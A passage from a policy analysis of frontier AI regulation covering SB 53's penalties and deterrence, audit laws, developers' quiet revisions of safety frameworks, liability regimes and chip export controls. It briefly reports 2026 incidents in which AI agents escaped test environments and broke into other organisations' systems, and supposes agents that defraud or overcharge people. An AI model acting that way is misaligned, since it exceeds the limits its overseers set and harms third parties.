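Unlike a licence, a duty to publish or to hire an auditor leaves the developer free to release its model, so the penalty for breaking the rule matters more. In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

p × F > G

where p is the probability of a sanction, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The probability combines several steps. Someone has to notice the violation, the authorities have to bring a case, and they have to win it. If the chances of these are 50, 50 and 60 percent, p is only 15 percent. The table applies this probability to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

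| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Expected fine if p is 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes | $150,000 |
| **New York, RAISE Act, later violations** | $3 million | About half an hour | $450,000 |
| **EU AI Act** | 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days | $225 million |

Suppose the company has promised a month of extra testing in its safety framework, and skipping it would let the company release a model a month early. The company earns about $4.2 billion a month, but it would gain much less than that by skipping the tests, because it would have kept selling its older models during the delay. If the early release adds $200 million in profit, the European fine is just large enough to deter the company. California's is far too small, since courts would have to find more than 1,300 separate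 violations before the expected fine exceeded the gain. If the delay did put the whole month's revenue at risk, even a guaranteed fine at the European maximum would equal only 36 percent of that revenue.

By contrast, if writing and publishing a framework costs the company $100,000 in staff time, an expected fine of $150,000 is enough to make compliance worthwhile. SB 53's penalties are therefore reasonable for getting companies to file documents but far too small to make them delay a valuable product. On this reasoning, a company should publish what the law requires and avoid promising anything expensive.

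The sum leaves out several things that can matter more than the fine. A company can lose sales if a court issues an injunction, which is an order to stop or change some conduct, or if the European Commission uses its power to withdraw a model. If a model that brings in half of the company's revenue is off the market for a month, the company could lose up to $2.1 billion, which is more than the largest European fine. The state may also have other laws to use, as California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 shows.

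A violation can damage a company's reputation with customers, investors and the officials it will deal with later. Many people also shape a company's decisions, and they weigh more than the expected fine. Lawyers usually start from the assumption that the company will obey the law, and some engineers joined because they care about safety. Staff can refuse to skip a test, or report that one was skipped. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and California's recent recommendations would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. This would raise p, the chance that a violation is caught, without raising the fine.

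These pressures work best when a violation is obvious. An engineer can object that the company promised 30 days of testing and did 10. It is much harder to object that the company did not "consider" further safeguards seriously enough, and that complaint would give a journalist little to report.

### New York City's hiring law

Paper compliance means meeting the wording of a duty without changing behaviour in the way the duty intended. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is a good earlier example of how an audit law can lead to paper compliance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) explains that since 5 July 2023, employers that use automated tools in hiring have had to get independent bias audits, publish the results and notify job applicants.

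In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The study can't show how many of the others broke the law, because an employer might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool plays too small a part in hiring for the law to apply. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, and outsiders can't distinguish these cases from violations. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It makes p very low in the deterrence calculation, because an inspector has to find out how a company makes its hiring decisions before a missing report can prove a violation.

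Almost all the audits that the students found reported an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which American employment law has long used as a rough warning level. The high ratios might mean that the tools are fair. They might also mean that employers with low ratios stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or decided that the law did not cover them, which would be a failure. The published audits would look the same in each case.

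*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, finds that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out data from certain periods as long as they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reviewed audits from the law's first period and identified problems with data reliability and with the measures of bias. They sell software for complying with the law, so they benefit from the view that audits need better tools, but their concerns are similar to the paper's.

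Missing reports should be less of a problem under the frontier AI laws. These laws cover few companies, which are mostly easy to identify, so journalists and officials would quickly notice if OpenAI or Google published no framework. The laws are more likely to repeat the problem of leaving too much to the auditor's discretion. Illinois's reference to best practices gives an auditor even less guidance on what to examine than New York City's rules do.

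### What developers did with their frameworks

xAI's brief and general framework shows how little a developer can publish and still comply with SB 53, even one whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns in public about the dangers of superintelligence. According to Bullock, California has no realistic way under the law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors. He still thinks a light approach was right for California, and regards thin documents as its price.

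SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how twelve developers have changed their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve, along with the changelogs and announcements explaining the revisions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

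For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes. For 252 of these changes (64 percent), a reader who had only the developer's account could not have learned that the commitment had changed in that direction. The accounts omitted 118 of the 252 completely. For the other 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type without making clear what had happened to it.

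Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the historical rate as an example. A later version dropped the number, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised in its framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version of the framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

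Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. In their accounts of the changes, developers did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments developers added in the same revisions. Including them, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. A company that dropped three old promises and added three better ones would look bad in the first count but reasonable in the second. Zhu codes whether a commitment became weaker but doesn't assess whether the change was wise, and some of the old commitments may have been impractical or obsolete.

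The coding also has limits. Claude models helped with the first round and did all of the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the twelve developers in the study. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a vague mention counted as an announcement, but matched his much more often on whether the developer had mentioned a change at all. The finding that 30 percent of changes went unmentioned is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

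None of this isolates the effect of SB 53. The share of changes that developers did not clearly announce was 60 percent in the three pairs completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few pairs. The comparison is also limited because, leaving aside Anthropic's redlines, which mark every edit, only two developers have an explained revision on each side of the date. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. The other pairs come from different companies before and after. European rules and commercial pressure were also changing, and nobody knows what the later rate would have been without SB 53. The study does show that a duty to justify changes has not been enough to make them easy to see.

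The wording of one of Anthropic's policies is better evidence that the law changed something. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its promise to justify material updates within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly, and Anthropic would have had little reason to choose that wording otherwise. The company also promised a changelog, which the law doesn't require, but it has withdrawn the first three versions of the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them. When Anthropic revised its main safety policy, it also moved commitments on security audits into the compliance framework without explaining the connection. The law may therefore have affected where Anthropic makes its promises as well as what it promises.

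Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline would meet this duty automatically. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlines, it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed or obscured two. The duty would take developers very little effort. It would not stop them from weakening a commitment, but it would give auditors, officials and employees something specific to object to.

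### The verdicts after a year and the case for light rules

When SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described it as a flexible framework whose requirements companies could fill in as they established best practices. Its later report, *Trust but Verify* (2026) by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, still supports the approach. They argue that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they make rules too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait too long. SB 53 responds to this problem by producing evidence. It leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose how those practices work, and gives public bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims.

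Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps in a policy that depends on verification. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not estimate how much the law has reduced any risk. Since working on the report, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

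A serious argument for light rules is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. John Bailey, who wrote AEI's October study of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. The Reason Foundation adds that SB 53 leaves room for experiments and gives the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge.

Bailey also argues that transparency laws hold developers to their safety commitments. Zhu's findings weaken this argument, because a developer can rewrite a commitment without readers knowing. They don't weaken the argument for flexibility, since a company could revise its framework as often as it liked and still publish a complete list of changes.

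The claim about data can be tested. If officials learned of dangerous incidents from SB 53's confidential reports earlier than they would have from the press or the companies' own announcements, the law gave California valuable information at low cost. Officials could publish the number of reports and how quickly they arrived without revealing sensitive details, and the public would learn more about the law's first year from those figures than from another set of published frameworks.

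In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more political case. Some members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but the administration prefers a light approach and could veto any bill. This is a good reason to expect a modest bill to have better prospects in Washington, but it doesn't show that such a bill would reduce risk.

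California's government has now concluded that transparency is not enough. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The Governor of California justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. These incidents weaken the case for waiting for more evidence before adding stronger duties. They do not prove that SB 53 failed, because the law mainly requires developers to describe and report risks, and nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without it.

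Several of the recommendations address weaknesses in the existing laws. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, so officials could act while a response could still help. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove much of the pressure to please a client. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

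One recommendation is that California fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. This could work against the other recommendations. If audits are compulsory, the surcharge won't reduce their number, but it will widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a quick one. A flat charge on large developers could raise the same money without that effect.

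The recommendations need new legislation, and lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. According to Lost Coast Outpost, officials could order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That would give the state a sanction large enough to matter to a $50 billion company, but only in an emergency. The maximum fine for an ordinary violation, such as skipping a month of required tests, would remain $1 million unless the legislature raises it.

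## Liability: how the prospect of paying damages changes precautions

SB 53's maximum fine is the same whether a violation harms nobody or leads to a thousand deaths. Damages grow with the injury, so they give a company a reason to care how dangerous its models are, as well as whether its documents are in order. The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The threat of damages works only if victims can win their cases and the company can pay.

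### Negligence and strict liability

A developer is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Strict liability removes the first condition, so the developer pays damages for harm its model causes even if it was careful. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for defective products and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous.

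Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution makes the harm less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

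Suppose a developer plans to release a model with a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A $3 million filter would cut the chance to 1 percent, averting $10 million of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. Further testing would then cut the chance to 0.6 percent, but it would cost $8 million and avert only $4 million of expected harm, so reasonable care doesn't require it. The table shows the developer's total expected cost in millions of dollars, assuming that it can pay and that victims can prove their cases.

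| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total under negligence | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Filter** | 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| **Filter and further testing** | 11 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The developer buys the filter and skips the testing under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $10 million of expected harm, and this can decide whether the developer releases the model at all. If the release would earn $12 million before these costs, the developer gains $9 million under negligence and releases the model. Under strict liability it would lose $1 million, so it does not release it.

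Holding back is the right decision if nobody else gains from the release. But if the model is worth $30 million more to users than they pay for it, strict liability blocks a release that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence largely on this ground, since general-purpose models produce many benefits that their developers can't charge for. A developer that had to pay for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis might stop its model from discussing diagnoses, even if the model helped far more patients than it harmed.

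Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, favours strict liability. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a separate paper, he argues that current science can't predict or prevent some dangerous AI behaviour, so in those cases a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken.

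Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good one for a model with obvious dangers and few benefits. In the example above, however, a jury would have to weigh the developer's earnings and the public's uncounted gains against the remaining risk, which is much harder than deciding whether the developer should have bought a $3 million filter.

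### The judgment-proof problem

A company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If A is the company's assets, its expected payment under strict liability is

p × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the harm and min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. A company worth $100 billion that faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm expects to pay $1 billion, although the expected harm is $10 billion. It would therefore reject a $2 billion safety programme that removed the risk entirely, even though the programme would leave society $8 billion better off.

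The most an AI company could pay in damages may be less than its market value. Investors value AI companies largely for their future profits, and a disaster could wipe out much of that value before any victim collected.

Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger harm costs it nothing more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason, because a jury might find that a careful developer owes nothing.

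In the article's second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows its expected cost, in millions of dollars, under strict liability and under two versions of negligence.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
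|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Basic** | 10 | 1% | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| **Advanced** | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| **Comprehensive** | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. The figures support this only for the advanced regime. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, but a developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, so liability cannot make the comprehensive regime worth its price. If courts required it, the developer would choose the basic regime and fall short of the standard. The comprehensive regime is much the best for society. Its total cost, including expected harm, is $400 million, compared with about $1 billion for the advanced regime and $2 billion for the basic one.

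The leading developers have far more than $5 billion, so they would spend more on safety than this developer would. But the same problem would arise for them with larger disasters.

### Claims that fail or never begin

Even a rich developer avoids liability if its victims can't prove their cases. In a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim would have to show that the test would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this hard to prove.

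Ramakrishnan expects courts to help victims prove their claims. When a manufacturer fails to warn customers of a danger, for example, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting victims take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if they show that a model clearly malfunctioned, such as by urging a child to commit suicide. This would answer much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint that victims can't prove what happened inside a company's laboratory. It would help less when a model worked as designed and a criminal misused it.

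Causation is harder to prove for open models, whose weights anyone can download. If an attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, the company's logs may connect the model to the attack, but an attacker who runs a downloaded copy leaves no such record. Because plaintiffs must prove causation, developers have a perverse incentive to release models in the form that they can't monitor or withdraw.

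Some harms are too small for each victim to sue over. If an AI agent overcharges a million people by $40 each, the total is $40 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action can combine the claims, unless customers have signed away the right to bring one. At the other extreme, a war or a collapse of government could leave no court to hear a claim. Human extinction would leave no claimants either. The expected damages for such a disaster are zero under any liability rule, however rich the developer is.

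The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. If a test reveals a danger, victims can use the result as evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew, which can lead to much larger damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". A legal duty to test would mean companies could no longer choose not to look.

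### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. These are damages beyond the victim's loss, and courts normally award them for malice or reckless indifference. Weil would also let courts award them when a model causes a harm that its developer can pay for, if the case shows that the developer risked a much larger harm that it could not pay for.

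A simple version of the calculation is

D = U ÷ n

where D is the punitive award in each case, U is the expected harm that ordinary liability leaves uncovered and n is the number of smaller cases the developer can expect. The company worth $100 billion expected to pay $1 billion of a $10 billion expected harm, so U is $9 billion. If it can expect nine smaller cases, an award of $1 billion in each would close the gap. If there is only a one in ten chance of a single smaller case, the award would have to be $90 billion, or nearly everything the company owns.

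The proposal therefore suits dangers that are often preceded by smaller harms. A series of small thefts by AI agents, for example, might reveal the risk of a large one. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no smaller cases, and its developer would pay no damages before the disaster.

American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. If each smaller case involved $50 million in harm, an award of $1 billion would be 20 times the compensation. The court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A legislature could drop the requirement of recklessness, but it couldn't override these limits.

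Someone would also have to estimate U. If the victim's expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the developer's expert puts it at 0.001 percent, their figures for U differ by a factor of a thousand. Existing law usually prices this risk at zero, though, so even a rough estimate could be more accurate. The larger the award for a small incident, the more a company gains by hiding the incident, so Weil's proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

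### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. Insurance adds to the money available for victims. If safer companies pay lower premiums, it also gives each developer a reason to reduce its risk every year.

There is good evidence for this effect in fuel storage and in oil and gas production. In a 2011 paper, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in Michigan after the state closed a fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, which made owners turn to private insurers. They found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In a 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental record, and that some production moved to larger firms with better records.

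Insurers could price coverage for tank leaks because they knew each tank's age and design and had data on many past leaks. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. They may be able to price coverage for fraud or break-ins by AI agents, since these incidents are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes. If insurance is compulsory and insurers refuse to cover a risk at any price, models that pose that risk are effectively banned, and insurers decide which models reach the market.

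The amount of cover is also limited. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. If the company worth $100 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, its expected cost for the $1 trillion disaster would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, which is still only 12 percent of the expected harm.

### Who pays for what an agent does

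An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to use it, such as the owner of a computer system it breaks into. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a model maker, a cloud provider, a business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task may all have contributed to the harm.

Existing American law covers these cases poorly. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A federal trial court held in 2025 that Character.AI's companion chatbots were products, which would make strict liability for defects possible. The parties later agreed to settle, and state courts have not resolved whether software in general is a product.

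Negligence law also usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

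Under California's AB 316, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the usual elements of negligence, which the California Legislature lists as a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage.

Several proposals would go further. The table includes the two main European measures for comparison.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When a developer would pay |
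|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** | Senate bill from September 2025 | For careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective product even if it took all possible care |
| **Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents** | Senate bill from autumn 2026 | If it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities |
| **CLAIM Act** | House draft from October 2026 | For harm its agents cause, even if it took reasonable care |
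| **Revised EU Product Liability Directive** | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | If defective software injures someone or damages private property or data |
| **EU AI Liability Directive** | Withdrawn in 2025 | Under national fault rules, with easier proof for victims |

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the *AI LEAD Act* to treat AI systems as products. The bill defines "harm" to include financial injury and emotional distress, which would fill the main gap in negligence law. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. Companies could not use their terms of service to make customers waive their rights. If the developer were insolvent, the victim could sue the deployer, the business or person using the system. This would give victims a second source of compensation, although many deployers are smaller than the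 developers.

The bill's strict liability provision applies to a product that was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". A developer has not sold or distributed a model it is still testing, so the provision might not cover the 2026 incidents that revived interest in liability in Washington, in which agents broke out of test environments.

Hawley's newer bill, written with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking directly. It would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Its standard of "reasonable limits" resembles negligence, so a victim would still have to show what the developer should have done. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove that burden. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes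 the act as making it easier for third parties to sue. Under either standard, victims still could not collect damages that a bankrupt developer had no money to pay.

A general duty of care would change less than its supporters may hope, because negligence law already imposes one for physical injuries. A new duty would add most if it covered financial loss or if regulators could enforce it before anyone was hurt. Senate negotiators are discussing one, and a discussion draft from March 2026 contains another, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). New liability laws became more likely in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They are preparing bills on the subject, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

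The revised European product liability directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent broke into would have to rely on national law. A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew when it saw no prospect of agreement, would have made fault easier to prove in such cases.

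### Caution, uncertain verdicts and open models

Companies often complain that they can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable. The developer in the first table might buy the further testing, which costs $8 million and averts only $4 million of harm, because it fears a jury would demand it. If it skips the testing and loses in court, it bears the remaining $10 million of expected harm. It would therefore buy the testing only if it put the chance of losing above 80 percent. If juries might award three times the victims' loss, a 27 percent chance would be enough. Uncertainty over whether a company must pay leads to much more caution when awards have no clear limit.

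Suppliers can also be too cautious. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants after patients began suing the large companies that supplied the plastics in them. The suppliers' legal risk sharply reduced new patents for implants but had no significant effect on patents for the plastics themselves. Developers of general-purpose models are in a similar position, because thousands of other businesses build on their work. If developers refused to supply hospitals or schools, those users would bear much of the loss.

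Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a "carrot" approach, in which companies receive immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Immunity would remove a company's reason to avoid tests that might produce damaging evidence, but also its reason to do more than the auditor requires. The effect on precautions would therefore depend on how demanding the audit was.

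Strict liability could have its largest effect on open models. A developer that gives away a model's weights earns little from each user and can't withdraw or repair copies already in use. A company with substantial assets would probably stop releasing open models if it had to pay for every misuse. Companies with few assets could continue, because they would have little to lose in court.

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, on product liability, would hold a model's original developer responsible as the manufacturer unless someone else had made substantial and unforeseeable changes to the model. Criminals often remove a model's safeguards, and developers can easily foresee this, so the exception might not protect many developers of open models.

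Dean Ball prefers liability to licensing. His draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), tells courts to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it, but creates no presumption either way. A court could count an open release against a developer because the company can't recall the model, or in its favour because someone else was running it. This lets courts fit the rule to each case, but a company planning an open release would learn little from the draft about what it might have to pay.

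### Evidence from medicine, products and pollution

Researchers have measured how liability affects behaviour in several fields. They usually track people or companies before and after a legal change and compare them with others that the change did not affect.

In medicine, the evidence that liability changes what doctors do is stronger than the evidence that it improves patients' health. American soldiers on active duty can't sue over treatment at military hospitals, but their family members can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study and found that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits has little medical value. A 2022 study by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black was more favourable to liability. It found that in five states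 that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, preventable hospital complications rose relative to states without new caps.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft that were at least 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident when they reached that age and the liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. We can infer little from this about AI catastrophes, because the victims of an engineered epidemic could not have prevented it by using a chatbot more carefully.

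Pollution is a closer comparison, since it also harms outsiders and can cost more than the polluter owns. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the affected subsidiaries with others and found that the change increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they spent less on pollution control, not because they produced more.

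Companies can also restructure to avoid paying damages. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that efforts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly put a risky agent in a subsidiary with few assets. A liability bill that doesn't let victims collect from the parent company would give developers a reason to do this.

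These studies support the claim that companies take less care when they expect to pay less in damages. The measured effects are modest, and they come from harms frequent enough for researchers to count and insurers to price. A supporter of the CLAIM Act could cite them as grounds for expecting the law to reduce thefts and break-ins by AI agents, but the studies do not estimate how much it would reduce the chance of a disaster that bankrupted the developer.

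## Compute-based instruments: export controls, chip tracking and limits on training compute

American courts and regulators have little power over an AI developer in Beijing, but the developer needs chips, and the best ones come from a few companies that the United States and its allies can regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips or operations.

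As of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the production of the most advanced logic chips, and its only rivals were Samsung and Intel. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. While production stays this concentrated, a government that can influence these firms can affect nearly every frontier developer in the world.

### Four instruments

Writers often discuss four instruments together as "compute governance", but the instruments bind different parties and change different things.

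| Instrument | Who must act | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | Sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment | How much computing power buyers in certain countries can own | What owners do with the chips they have |
| **Reporting by data centres and cloud companies** | Companies that run or rent out large clusters | What officials know about large training runs and the customers behind them | Whether the runs go ahead |
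| **Hardware verification** | Chipmakers, and later the chips' owners | Whether an outsider can confirm where a chip is or what it has computed | Everything, unless another rule uses the information |
| **A cap on training compute** | Developers | The size of the largest legal training run | Progress from better algorithms, better data and reasoning at run time |

Of the four, governments have the most experience with export controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced a form of reporting for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. It also made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a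 company had a reason to mislead.

### What the chip controls are for

The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Supporters give three reasons for the controls, and each implies a different test of success.

One aim of export controls is to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. A military project might need only a few thousand chips, so small leaks matter a lot, and controls that cut China's total supply by 90 percent could still fail.

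Another aim is to keep an American lead. Here the ratio between the two countries' computing power matters, and a leak does harm in proportion to its size. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both aims coming up at a hearing in December 2026. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of a race that America must win. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, warned against letting the Chinese military use American AI against the United States.

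The third aim, reducing the risk of a catastrophe, is the hardest to connect to chip controls. The controls place no limits on American developers, whose agents were responsible for the best-known break-ins of 2026. The controls reduce this risk only if weaker or later Chinese models make the world safer, or if American developers use their lead to be more careful.

All three aims depend on the same sequence of steps: the controls deny China chips, this reduces its computing power, its developers therefore train weaker models or train them later, and some risk is reduced as a result. The evidence is best for the early steps.

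### How much computing power reaches China

To get computing power, Chinese developers can buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them, rent them in data centres abroad, or use chips made in China. A sales ban stops only the legal purchases and gives buyers a reason to use the other three options. If a ban blocks the sale of a million chips, but smugglers then bring in 300,000 and Chinese factories make an extra 200,000, the ban has reduced China's supply by 500,000.

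Legal chip sales to China have depended on decisions by both the US and Chinese governments. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 US rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department required licences for them in April 2025. They had as much computing power as about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases, ostensibly to encourage the use of domestic chips, as the think tank IFP reports.

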